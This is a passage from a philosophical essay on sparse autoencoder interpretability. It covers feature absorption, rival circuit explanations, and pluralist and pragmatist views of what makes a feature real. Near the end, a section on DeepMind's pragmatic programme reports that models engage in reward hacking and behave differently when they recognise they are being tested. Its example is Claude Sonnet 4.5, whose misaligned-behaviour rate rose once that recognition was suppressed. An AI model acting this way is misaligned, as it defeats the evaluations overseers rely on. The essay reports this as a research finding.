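The decomposition is weaker evidence that "Einstein" is nothing more than a combination. The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, which leaves room for a component specific to Einstein. Bricken and colleagues suggest another reason: related features might have similar directions because they require similar predictions. An Einstein feature could share a component with a scientist feature for that reason and still have its own role in the network, so decomposing a direction does not show that the network uses only the components.

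### Feature absorption

Splitting is fairly harmless when the new latents together cover the same inputs as the old one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". Anyone who wants a general "starts with L" feature can use both.

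They also found a less orderly pattern, which they call feature absorption. A latent seems to track a general property but fails to activate on certain examples, because a more specific latent represents the general direction there. In a Gemma dictionary of about 16,000 latents, one appeared to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on the token "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead.

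Chanin and colleagues checked that the second latent carried the missing information. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses labelled examples to find a direction, to detect the first letter of a token. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activated on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction. Removing the "short" latent sharply reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter, while removing only the part that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect.

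The arithmetic resembles the colour-and-shape case, except that absorption needs no extra latents. Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for whatever else is particular to the token "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The token's activation is a + b. Latents along a and b reconstruct it with a sparsity penalty of 2. If the second latent points along a + b instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone with a penalty of 1.41, while the first latent is inactive. The two dictionaries handle other S-words equally well.

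Using a toy model with four perpendicular features, Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the problem arises because features occur together. Their SAE recovered all four features when each occurred independently. When the researchers made one feature occur only alongside another, its latent absorbed the other's direction. They then found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the SAE's size or sparsity did not remove it.

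These results favour the artefact reading for at least this kind of change. Linear probes detected first letters better than any SAE latent did, so the information was present in the activations in a simple form. The gap at "short" therefore comes from the dictionary rather than the network.

### Why optimal dictionaries split hierarchies

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, argues that successful optimisation produces absorption, so it is not a training failure that better optimisation could fix. He studies an idealised version of the problem that keeps the usual loss but allows any non-negative latent values, whether or not an SAE's encoder could compute them.

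Dorrell derives conditions that every optimal dictionary must meet. They rule out a latent that is active only when another latent is active. Suppose a dictionary has latents for "dog" and "labrador". Every labrador is a dog, so the "labrador" latent is active only when the "dog" latent is. Dorrell shows that some small change to such a dictionary always lowers the loss, unless the two latents have identical directions.

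Two arrangements avoid this instability. In splitting, the dictionary has a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general. In absorption, it keeps a "dog" latent that does not activate for breeds with their own latents. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one category is "dog, but none of the listed breeds". *Tree SAE* (2026) gives a similar example of splitting, with one latent for commas and another for question marks but none for punctuation in general.

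Dorrell also argues that, given enough latents, splitting ends with each input activating just one latent, aligned with its activation, because this gives the lowest loss. Inputs whose activations lie in the same direction from the offset c can share a latent, and inputs very close to c need none. Otherwise, the dictionary becomes a list of the recorded activations. This is a problem for Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, because under this loss an unlimited dictionary would not settle on a set of general features.

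Dorrell tested these conditions on about 3,700 latents from an SAE trained on GPT-2 activations and found no violations among 14 million pairs. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to other layers of the model, to French and German Wikipedia, or to code. So an SAE can fail the conditions, and this one meets them on the kind of data it was trained on. But the conditions are necessary, not sufficient, and the theory leaves out the limits of a real encoder.

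If Dorrell is right, the absence of a general "dog" latent from a large dictionary is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent dogs in general. Even if the network did, an optimal dictionary would split or absorb the feature.

### Changing the objective

One response is to train a dictionary at several sizes at once. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduces an SAE of this kind, named after Russian nesting dolls. As *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains, the user chooses a series of increasing sizes, and training adds up the reconstruction errors from using only the first few latents, then a larger initial set, and so on up to the whole dictionary. The early latents must therefore reconstruct the input reasonably well without the later ones.

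The "short" example shows how this discourages absorption. Suppose the first stretch contains only the "starts with S" latent. If that latent is inactive on "short", the stretch rebuilds nothing and its squared error is ‖a + b‖² = 2. If the latent is active with value 1, the error is ‖b‖² = 1. Absorption still reduces the penalty from 2λ to 1.41λ, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1/(2 − √2), about 1.7.

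In a toy model with parent and child features, the standard SAE absorbed the parent and the Matryoshka SAE did not. On language models, according to a summary in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026), Matryoshka SAEs greatly reduce absorption and produce fewer combined latents, with slightly worse reconstruction. Since only the training objective changes and the network stays the same, this again supports reading absorption as an artefact. It does not make the new dictionary canonical, because researchers choose the nested sizes and, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* points out, the method does not guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels.

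Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs can also recover general features if they are large enough and allow enough active latents per input. Their theory predicts that a general latent may disappear at medium sizes and return at larger ones. They tested this on the SAEs they trained on Google's text-embedding model, using words that start with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which the best general "a" latent was active.

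| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents in the dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" were active on most of those words in place of the general latent. With 131,072, the general latent was active on nearly all of them again, alongside specific latents for each beginning.

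This is the best evidence for the progress reading, because we wouldn't expect the general latent to return if the zoom were endless or splitting were unavoidable. The labels came from spelling, not another SAE, so the result doesn't depend on treating the largest dictionary as correct. But Peng and colleagues had also raised the number of active latents allowed per input from 32 to 128. When they allowed 128 in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause of splitting, which gives considerable support to the artefact reading.

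Peng and colleagues' largest SAE on this model also contained 114,762 parent–child pairs, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. That seems to contradict Dorrell, who rules out strict hierarchies, but the two probably differ because they use different sparsity rules. Dorrell's loss penalizes the sum of the latent values, so replacing two latents with one always lowers the penalty. Peng and colleagues' SAEs limit the number of active latents but don't penalize their values, so activating a general latent adds no penalty as long as the total stays within the limit.

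The two also disagree about very large dictionaries. Peng and colleagues assume a finite list of features that occur in every combination with freely varying strengths, so no finite set of single-purpose latents could cover all the activations. Dorrell considers a finite collection of recorded activations and a dictionary large enough to fit each one. Experiments have not settled which case is relevant in practice. Peng and colleagues stopped at 131,072 latents and studied only embedding models, so their apparently stable features might still split in a larger dictionary or look different in a model that generates text.

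### How far one size translates into another

The zoom reading requires a rule for translating claims made with a dictionary of one size into claims made with a dictionary of another. Stitching supplies part of this rule by identifying which latents to exchange and which to add, and the resulting dictionaries still reconstruct activations well. But it works only once both dictionaries have been trained, and its threshold differed between GPT-2 and Gemma.

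Meta-SAEs translate the other way, from specific latents to more general ones, but they translate only the latents' directions, not the conditions under which the latents are active. Peng and colleagues describe a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 that mixed the word "transform", the Transformers film franchise, electrical transformers and a broad feature for change. Its direction was roughly a weighted sum of the corresponding directions in the largest dictionary, yet many inputs that activated the broad change feature did not activate the mixed latent. Knowing the parts of a latent's direction is therefore not enough to tell when the latent is active.

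For the base64 latents and the two L latents, a simple rule seems to work: the general feature is present when any of the specific latents is active. This rule fails under absorption. To recover "starts with S", a researcher must combine the main latent with the "short" latent and any others that have absorbed the direction. The labels don't show which latents these are, so finding them takes labelled examples or editing experiments. A perspectival realist can still truthfully describe the main latent as "starts with S, except in certain words", but this description has arbitrary exceptions and is not a coarser view of the same structure.

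There is also little evidence that dictionary size corresponds to the level of detail a question needs. Leask and colleagues used the single best latent from each GPT-2 dictionary to predict properties such as the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. Across eight datasets, accuracy varied irregularly with dictionary size, and the pattern depended on the dataset. If size worked like resolution, small dictionaries should have predicted such broad properties better more consistently.

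Peng and colleagues' theory predicts instead that growing dictionaries recover features roughly in order of how often they occur in the training data. In their experiments, common features were more likely to persist at larger sizes. On this account, a dictionary may include a fine distinction within a common subject before it includes even a broad feature of a rare one. A researcher might therefore get more detail about a rare subject by training on more text about it than by enlarging the dictionary.

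## Pluralism about decompositions that disagree

If dictionaries of different sizes do not translate cleanly into one another, researchers have several decompositions of the same activations. How much pluralists concede by accepting them all depends on whether the decompositions conflict or merely differ.

### Different questions, different detail and rivalry

Two decompositions conflict when they imply claims about the network that cannot all be true. They can have different latents without conflicting, since "this direction tracks Arabic script" and "that direction tracks politeness" can both be true. A conflict arises when someone also claims that one decomposition is the network's own, or that nothing outside it affects the behaviour.

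Some decompositions differ because researchers use them to answer different questions. Explaining why a model predicts Arabic characters requires different features from explaining why it refuses a request. Other decompositions address the same question at different levels of detail, for example with one base64 latent or with three more specific ones. Rival decompositions address the same question at the same level of detail and pass the same tests, but give different accounts of what the network computes or where it computes it.

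A realist can accept two decompositions that answer different questions, since they concern different facts, or two that differ in detail, since the coarser one can follow from the finer one. Neither explanation works for rival decompositions, so only these trouble a realist, by raising the problem of underdetermination.

The philosopher Margaret Morrison argued in *One Phenomenon, Many Models* (2011) that calling rival models perspectives can be too easy a way to deal with them. Her example is the atomic nucleus, for which physicists have more than thirty models. The liquid drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of fluid, in which each proton or neutron interacts strongly with its neighbours. It gives good estimates of the energy that holds nuclei together and helps explain fission. The shell model treats each proton or neutron as moving almost independently in a shared field of force.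 It explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons are unusually stable.

Morrison objected to describing the nucleus as a drop from one perspective and a set of shells from another, because the models contradict each other about what the nucleus is like and physicists cannot merge them into one consistent account. Calling the models perspectives does not settle what the nucleus is like. It leaves only the claim that each model predicts some measurements well, which an instrumentalist already accepts.

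The same objection applies to features. Someone who describes two conflicting dictionaries as perspectives on a network should be able to say which fact about the network each one describes and how those facts fit together. Otherwise, calling them perspectives only restates the disagreement or makes truth relative to a perspective.

### An exhaustive search for rivals

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether more than one explanation of the same behaviour could meet the same standards. An explanation, in their sense, consists of an algorithm and the place in the network where it runs. They trained networks on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for the researchers to enumerate and test candidate explanations.

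Their main example is a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network has two hidden layers of three neurons each. People can build XOR from simpler logic gates in many ways, for instance as "at least one input is 1, and not both". The task is to identify which gates the network uses and which neurons compute them.

Researchers usually approach such a task in one of two ways. In the circuit-first approach, they look for a part of the network that can do the task alone and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible part as a separate network and kept those that gave the right output on all the validation data. For each of these circuits, they looked for ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that a cut-off in the neuron's activation separated the gate's 0s from its 1s.

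In the algorithm-first approach, researchers propose an algorithm and look for neurons that could hold its intermediate values. They test a neuron with an interchange, in which they copy its activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output when the corresponding intermediate value is swapped. A placement of the algorithm in the network is perfect if the outputs match for every pair of inputs.

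Both approaches failed to give a unique answer at either step:

| Approach | What might have been unique | What the XOR network contained |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit-first | The circuit | 85 perfect circuits |
| Circuit-first | The interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Algorithm-first | The algorithm | Perfect placements for both algorithms tested |
| Algorithm-first | The placement | 159 across the two algorithms, without redundant ones |

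The first approach yields 45,543 explanations and the second yields 159. The true total is probably higher, because the researchers tested only two algorithms and the circuit-first search excluded gates spread over several neurons.

They then repeated the experiment with other gates, random seeds and network sizes. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one placement. Training a network on several gates at once lowered the counts, but going beyond four gates made no significant further difference. Training to a much lower loss slightly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of placements for each. Preferring the simplest explanation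 still left more than one candidate.

Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations in untrained networks that computed a gate by chance. Passing these tests is therefore not evidence that training gave the network an algorithm.

### What the explanations disagree about

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they share a goal and a method of simplification but differ in algorithm or location. Two explanations can meet this definition and both be true, so the counts may overstate real conflict.

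Some of the differences are only notational. For another XOR network, the researchers list four formulas with twelve perfect placements in total. Two of the formulas, "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)", become the same if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1 at the intermediate gates, and their placements use the same neurons. The other two formulas form a similar pair, so only six of the twelve placements are distinct.

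Other differences arise because the researchers had only two-valued logic gates to describe neurons with graded activations. In one circuit from the same network, a neuron's activation is low when both inputs are 1, higher when only one is, and highest when neither is. The neuron computes "not both" if the threshold is set at −0.003 and "neither" if it is set at 0.321, and both descriptions are correct.

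The disagreement about location looks more serious. In the list, the "at least one" gate can be placed at either of two neurons. An invented network with the same pattern shows how this can happen. Let neurons p and r each be 1 when at least one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Let q be 2 minus the number of inputs that are 1. The output is 1 when p + q + r is above 2.5.

| Inputs | p | q | r | Sum | Output |
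|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 and 1, in either order | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose one researcher says that p holds "at least one" and q holds "not both". This account passes every interchange test on p and q. For example, copying p from the run on 0 and 0 into the run on 0 and 1 lowers the sum to 2 and changes the output to 0, as the algorithm predicts. Another researcher assigns "at least one" to r instead, and that account also passes every test.

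The two accounts conflict only if each includes the claim that the other neuron plays no part. Both claims are false, since changing either neuron alone can change the output. A fuller account, in which p and r both hold "at least one" and q counts inputs, explains why each of the simpler accounts passed its tests. We don't know how many of the 45,702 explanations would combine in this way, but at least some apparent rivals are incomplete descriptions that their supporters take to be complete.

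### From small networks to large ones

The experiments show that more than one explanation can pass the tests. A researcher who finds one passing circuit in a large network, such as a language model, therefore needs further evidence to claim that it is the only one.

The results from small networks don't establish that a language model has millions of equally good explanations for each behaviour. In those networks, wider layers raised the number of explanations, while extra tasks lowered it. A language model has both wide layers and many tasks, and nobody can enumerate its explanations to check.

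Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its early layers have up to 128 neurons, but its last hidden layers have only three each. They found 3,209 valid circuits in the final part of the network, each of which could continue any valid circuit in the earlier part. The whole earlier part counts as a valid circuit because it trivially reproduces its own outputs, so the full network has at least 3,209 circuits unless one also requires the earlier part to be sparse. But they found all 3,209 in layers as narrow as those of the XOR network, so the result provides little evidence about wide layers.

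The experiments also concern neurons and logic gates, not directions in a dictionary. The number of explanations depends on which mappings between algorithm and network researchers allow, and if those mappings can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm can fit. For dictionaries, what each method builds into its results matters more.

### Methods that suit concepts of different shapes

Two SAEs can disagree because their encoders suit different arrangements of concepts. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) examines the region of activation space in which a latent is active. For a latent to respond only to one concept, that region must match the region the concept occupies, but the encoder's design limits which regions are possible.

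A standard SAE sets negative values to zero, so each latent is active on one side of a flat boundary and can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, which also set small positive values to zero. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents, so whether a latent is active depends on the values of the others, and each latent responds to a range of angles. This suits concepts that lie in different directions from the origin. Because every input gets the same number of active latents, it also suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

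Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on artificial data in which each concept was a cluster of points. They scored latents by F1, which is 1 when a latent is active on every point of a concept and on no others. Standard and JumpReLU latents reached 1 for a cluster that a flat boundary could separate, but never exceeded 0.5 for a cluster closer to the origin that no flat boundary could separate. In another test, with five clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, the TopK SAE explained 80% of the variation within a cluster only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

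The researchers also designed SpaDE, an SAE whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned reference point. It reached an F1 of 1 on both kinds of cluster and had the most specific latents on activations from a real vision model. However, the researchers built it for data with these properties and do not claim that it is best in general. It sometimes split a single cluster into smaller ones, and the study covered only mutually exclusive concepts.

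*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) draws a related contrast between methods that treat concepts as directions and methods that treat them as points. Suppose a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. A direction-based method can describe the circle with a few directions that span its plane, while a point-based method places landmarks around it. The two lists of units have little in common, but both can describe the circle correctly.

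The two descriptions of the circle need not conflict. But a standard SAE whose latents mix several known clusters has failed to separate them, and it would be wrong to call the mixture another perspective. Researchers know the right answer for artificial data, but they usually don't for a language model, so there they cannot easily tell a different description from a mistake.

### Sparse autoencoders and singular vectors

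Even the link between the number of latents and the level of detail depends on the method. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They paired each activation from an unsafe response with a similar one from a safe response and subtracted the safe activation from the unsafe one. They then decomposed the differences in two ways.

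The two methods were a small SAE with 16 latents and singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions one after another, each accounting for as much as possible of what the earlier ones left unexplained. Language models then described each direction's effect on the output and kept the directions that were relevant to the unsafe data, had the effect their descriptions predicted, and did not duplicate another direction.

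For one layer of the model Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers repeated the comparison with more dimensions:

| Number of dimensions | Surviving SAE directions | Surviving SVD directions |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 | 7 |
| 32 | 8 | 8 |
| 64 | 18 | 7 |
| 128 | 33 | 11 |

With more latents, the SAE gave finer concepts, such as separate directions for malware, software vulnerabilities and attacks that overload a website. The SVD concepts did not become finer, partly because asking SVD for 64 directions instead of 16 leaves the first 16 unchanged and adds 48 that account for less of the data. A larger SAE is trained from scratch, so all of its directions can change.

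The exact counts are tentative because they come from one model, layer and dataset. The judging process also adds noise, since fewer of the 64 SVD directions survived than of the 32 in the previous row, even though the 64 include all 32.

Across two models and two datasets, the 16-dimensional SVD and SAE decompositions scored similarly on how consistently each direction changed the output, but the directions often had different meanings. In one layer of Llama 3.1, the only surviving SVD direction made the model use the word "online", while the SAE gave four directions, for disruption, emotional manipulation, hacking and explosives. Hiramatsu and colleagues do not claim that either decomposition is canonical, and recommend choosing between the methods based on the concepts and application a researcher has in mind.

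This doesn't mean that the SAE invented its directions. When the researchers replaced them with randomly chosen differences between activations, only 13 survived across all eight combinations of model, layer and dataset, compared with 36 for the SAE. The two lists can also differ without conflicting, since adding "online" and adding "hacking" can both have the effects described. They would conflict if each were presented as a complete list of the steering vector's parts.

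### Permissive and integrative pluralism

Hasok Chang defends a permissive pluralism in *Is Water H₂O?* (2012). He argues that science does better when several systems of practice develop side by side, even if they conflict. He thinks, for example, that chemists abandoned the theory of phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, too early. Keeping several systems gives scientists alternatives if the favoured one fails, and the systems can serve different aims, compete and borrow from one another. A system still has to achieve something to deserve support.

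In the XOR case, every explanation gets a perfect score on its tests. The best reason a permissive pluralist has for keeping several is that they may differ on a test nobody has run. Such a test exists for the network with p, q and r, because one account implies that changing r has no effect, and an edit shows that it does. Permissive pluralism is good advice until that experiment is run, but afterwards there is no reason to keep treating the refuted claim as legitimate.

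Sandra Mitchell defends a more demanding view, integrative pluralism, in *Biological Complexity and Integrative Pluralism* (2003). Biologists have several models of how insect colonies divide their labour, which may include one based on genetic differences between workers and another on how individuals learn. Each model describes what one cause would do under idealised conditions, so the models need not conflict. To explain an actual colony, biologists have to work out how the causes combine there, and the answer may differ between colonies.

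This works well for the invented network, because the fuller account keeps what is right about placing "at least one" at p or at r and shows where each placement is incomplete. The 85 circuits may combine in a similar way, as evidence that the network contains several parts that could each compute XOR alone. But this evidence concerns what each part does after researchers delete everything else, and it does not establish how much each part contributes when the whole network runs.

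As an integrated account takes in more neurons and finer values, it approaches a full list of the network's weights and activations, which is accurate but explains little to a person. Integration is also not always possible. Morrison thinks it fails for the nuclear models, for example. It is more likely to work for networks, because researchers have the complete arithmetic and can check a combined account against it.

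### The monist reply

A monist holds that there is one correct explanation and that disagreement only shows the criteria are too weak. Méloux and colleagues mention stricter criteria that might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for all the network's internal states, or requiring researchers to show that whatever they leave out makes no difference. The second criterion rules out both of the exclusive accounts of p and r.

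Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, come close to this view. They argue that a network that generalises well contains a unique "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the activations it predicts match the network's at every layer, not just at the output. This standard rules out the account on which q holds "not both", because that account gives q the same value for 0 and 0 as for 0 and 1, whereas the true values are 2 and 1.

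The monist's argument for a unique target is a version of the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, which holds that an explanation's success in prediction would be a miracle if the explanation were not at least approximately true. But in the XOR network, thousands of explanations succeed perfectly on the same tests, so success on those tests cannot single one out. The monist must therefore rely on the stricter, layer-by-layer standard.

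An explanation can meet that standard exactly only by reproducing all the network's arithmetic. If an approximate match is enough, several simpler explanations may pass, and someone has to decide how close the match must be. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves accept that the best explanation depends on the interpreter's concepts, aims and desired precision. A monist can still say that there is one target and that people need different approximations to it, but this position allows much of what pluralists want.

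Layer-by-layer matching also helps less in choosing between dictionaries than between algorithms. The directions for Arabic script and register reconstruct the same activations as their two mixtures, so no comparison of activations, however strict, could favour either pair. Méloux and colleagues cite a similar case in physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics make identical predictions but posit different underlying entities. A monist about features therefore needs a criterion other than fit to the activations, such as which directions later layers use separately, and must argue that it identifies the network's own units rather than the ones people find convenient.

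## Pragmatism and the usefulness of features

Pragmatists accept or reject a feature by what it enables people to do, rather than by its fit to the activations. The directions for script and register, a and r, rebuild the same activations as their mixtures u and v. However, changing the script by δ without changing the register takes one edit along a but two edits of δ/√2 along u and v. A pragmatist can prefer a and r for that reason without claiming that they fit the network better.

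Pragmatists and instrumentalists both value features for their usefulness, but they differ over what it means to call a feature real. Instrumentalists, like constructive empiricists, keep the ordinary idea that a real feature would be a part of the network, but do not require useful features to meet that standard. Pragmatists question the standard. They doubt that the word "real" adds anything if people can rely on a feature in every way they could rely on a part of the network.

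### Peirce and James on practical consequences

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce set out the basic idea of pragmatism in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He argued that we grasp a concept by considering what effects its object could have that might matter in practice, and that our idea of those effects is the whole of the concept. For example, to call something hard is to say that many other substances will not scratch it.

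By this rule, "the model has an Arabic-script feature along d" means that strength along d will rise on new Arabic text, that removing it will make the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and so on. If two researchers agree about the result of every possible test but still argue about whether the feature is "really there", Peirce would say they have no real disagreement.

The rule covers possible tests as well as actual ones. Peirce discussed a diamond that forms inside a cushion of cotton and burns up before anyone presses on it. In 1878 he thought that whether such a diamond was hard was largely a matter of wording. He later held that it was hard because it would have resisted scratching. Claims about features require the later view because they cover inputs and edits that nobody will ever try.

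William James popularized the pragmatic method in *Pragmatism* (1907). In his best-known example, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends only on what "round" means. He does if it means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of the squirrel, beside it and behind it. Some questions about features are like this. Suppose a dictionary has a latent for each breed of dog but none for dogs in general, while a linear probe detects dogs easily. Whether the model "has a dog feature" depends on whether "feature" means a latent or a direction that a probe can read.

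James also applied the method to truth, describing true beliefs as those that are good to rely on in the long run and alongside our other beliefs. Peirce thought this too loose and renamed his own view to set it apart. He connected truth with the opinion that inquiry would settle on if pursued far enough. Without James's qualifications, a claim about a feature could count as true for anyone who found it useful. Joshi and colleagues have this danger in mind when they warn that undisciplined pragmatism lets researchers claim success on easy tasks and avoid harder questions about generalisation.

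### Chang on what coherent activity can rely on

Hasok Chang, who defends permissive pluralism, gives a pragmatist account of reality in *Realism for Realistic People* (2022). He starts from activities, such as measuring a temperature, rather than from statements. An activity is coherent when its actions fit together to achieve its aim. For Chang, something is real to the extent that people can carry out coherent activities by relying on its existence and properties. He treats the truth of statements in a similar way.

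Chang calls this realism because nobody can make an activity succeed just by wanting it to. The coin-toss latents fail on new text however much a researcher likes them. The Arabic latent supports several activities, including detecting Arabic text, suppressing Arabic output and predicting what an edit will do, so it is real to a considerable extent. The mixture u also supports some activities, if people describe it accurately. On Chang's account, then, features can be real to different degrees, and there is no unique list of them.

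A realist will object that this gets the explanation backwards. Suppressing Arabic output works because the direction carries information about script, so that success can't be what makes the feature real. Chang's definition avoids the crudest version of this objection because it refers to activities that people *can* carry out, so a feature can be real before anyone finds a use for it. But the realist can still ask why those activities would succeed. They would succeed because of the network's weights and activations, which were there before anyone relied on them, though these do not by themselves favour one list of features.

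### Evidence, definition or replacement

In an argument about features, usefulness can serve as evidence that a feature is real, as what it means for the feature to be real, or as a replacement for the question of whether it is real.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that shows how the roles differ. The latent separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the latent was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. In this dataset, the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space.

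Someone who treats usefulness as evidence will infer that the latent tracks some difference between the two sets of texts, and will run further tests to find out which difference it is. Someone who follows Chang will say there is no authorship feature, because sorting texts by author would fail once both sets ended with the same punctuation, while activities that rely on a punctuation feature would still work. Someone who replaces the question of whether a feature is real with whether it is useful will ask only whether the detector works on the texts it will be used on.

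These positions differ on useless features. If usefulness is only evidence that a feature is real, a network may have real features with no use, and failing to find a use for a feature is weak evidence that it isn't real. Researchers who ask whether a feature is useful instead of whether it is real have nothing to discuss about a useless one.

Success at controlling a model through a feature is better evidence that the network uses the feature than success at reading a property from the model. Joshi and colleagues cite work on BERT, an early language model, in which a linear probe identified words' parts of speech with over 97% accuracy. Other researchers removed the information such probes rely on, and BERT's language modelling hardly changed. The network therefore seems to have made little use of the direction, even though it was useful to people who wanted to read grammar from the activations.

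### Criteria that a feature can fail

"Useful" is too vague to test, since almost any latent is useful for something. Four criteria make it more precise:

1. **A named task.** The researcher says in advance what the feature is for and how to measure success. "Understanding the model" does not qualify until it yields a prediction that could be wrong.
2. **A simpler baseline at equal cost.** The feature must do better than the best simple method that has the same labelled data, computing power and effort. A latent for a phrase fails if a text search finds the phrase just as well.
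3. **Held-out data.** The feature must work on examples that played no part in choosing it, including the kind of data on which people intend to use it.
4. **An unplanned use.** The feature serves some purpose that played no part in the search for it.

Held-out data is essential because dictionaries are so large. If each latent had a one in ten thousand chance of fitting a task by accident, a dictionary of a million would contain about a hundred accidental fits. New examples expose most of these, but not a shortcut that the new examples share, such as the final full stop. An unplanned use can help expose such a shortcut, because a shortcut for one task is unlikely to work for an unrelated one. Failing this last criterion counts little against a feature, but passing it is good evidence that the feature tracks something beyond the original task.

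### A latent for ungrammatical sentences

Kantamneni and colleagues report enough about one latent to apply the criteria to it. The latent comes from an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B, and it activates on ungrammatical text. The task is to classify the sentences in CoLA, a standard dataset that labels English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The latent's AUC on test sentences was 0.76, which is useful but far from perfect.

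The unplanned use was finding errors in the dataset. The researchers looked at sentences that CoLA labels grammatical but on which the latent was active, and many of them looked ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 CoLA sentences, and the majority verdict contradicted 25% of the labels.

Comparison with a baseline weakens the case for the latent. Logistic regression, a standard method that finds a direction from labelled examples, revealed the same kind of error. Measured against the corrected labels, the latent, the regression and the original labels were all about equally accurate overall, but the latent did considerably better than the regression on the mislabelled sentences.

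An invented example illustrates this advantage. Suppose that 25 of 100 sentences are mislabelled. The latent classifies 15 of those 25 correctly and 60 of the other 75, while the regression classifies 7 of the 25 correctly and 68 of the 75. Both are 75% accurate. If a researcher checks every sentence on which a classifier disagrees with the label, the latent flags 30 sentences, of which 15 are mislabelled, and the regression flags 14, of which 7 are. Half the flags are correct in both cases, but the latent finds about twice as many errors.

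The latent therefore has some advantage for finding errors but none for grading sentences. A regression with a different cut-off might flag just as many errors. The corrected labels also came from language models, which may share Gemma's mistakes about grammar. Training a dictionary of a million latents takes far more compute than fitting a regression, so the comparison is fair only if the dictionary already exists or is used for many other tasks.

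### The programme at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, December 2025) is the best-known argument for judging interpretability by its usefulness. The team had worked towards ambitious reverse engineering, a nearly complete account of how a network computes its outputs. They now choose problems that they think matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well, and measure their progress on concrete tasks.

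They give two kinds of reason. First, models had become more interesting to study, because they now showed behaviour such as reward hacking and recognising that they were being tested. Researchers had also become better at training models to have a known problem, such as a hidden goal, which gives them a right answer to check against. Second, reverse engineering had disappointed the team. SAEs still had large reconstruction errors that showed no sign of shrinking, and superposition across layers remained unsolved. Networks also compensate for damage to their parts, which makes editing experiments hard to interpret.

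In this programme, a "North Star" is a goal that would directly help if achieved, such as stopping future models from behaving differently under test. A proxy task is a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. A proxy is good if success on it would persuade the researcher that the goal was closer. Researchers should try the simplest methods first, including prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop complicated ones only when those fail.

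The team's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but it was also good at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers built a steering vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the activations to weaken this recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. Despite years of work on SAEs, they did no better than this simple vector.

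Nanda and colleagues call ambitious reverse engineering one bet among several and say that interpretability can have an impact without it, though they do not say that it is useless or should stop. Their more controversial claim is that people should judge reverse engineering, like everything else, by its results on tasks and not by its approximation error.

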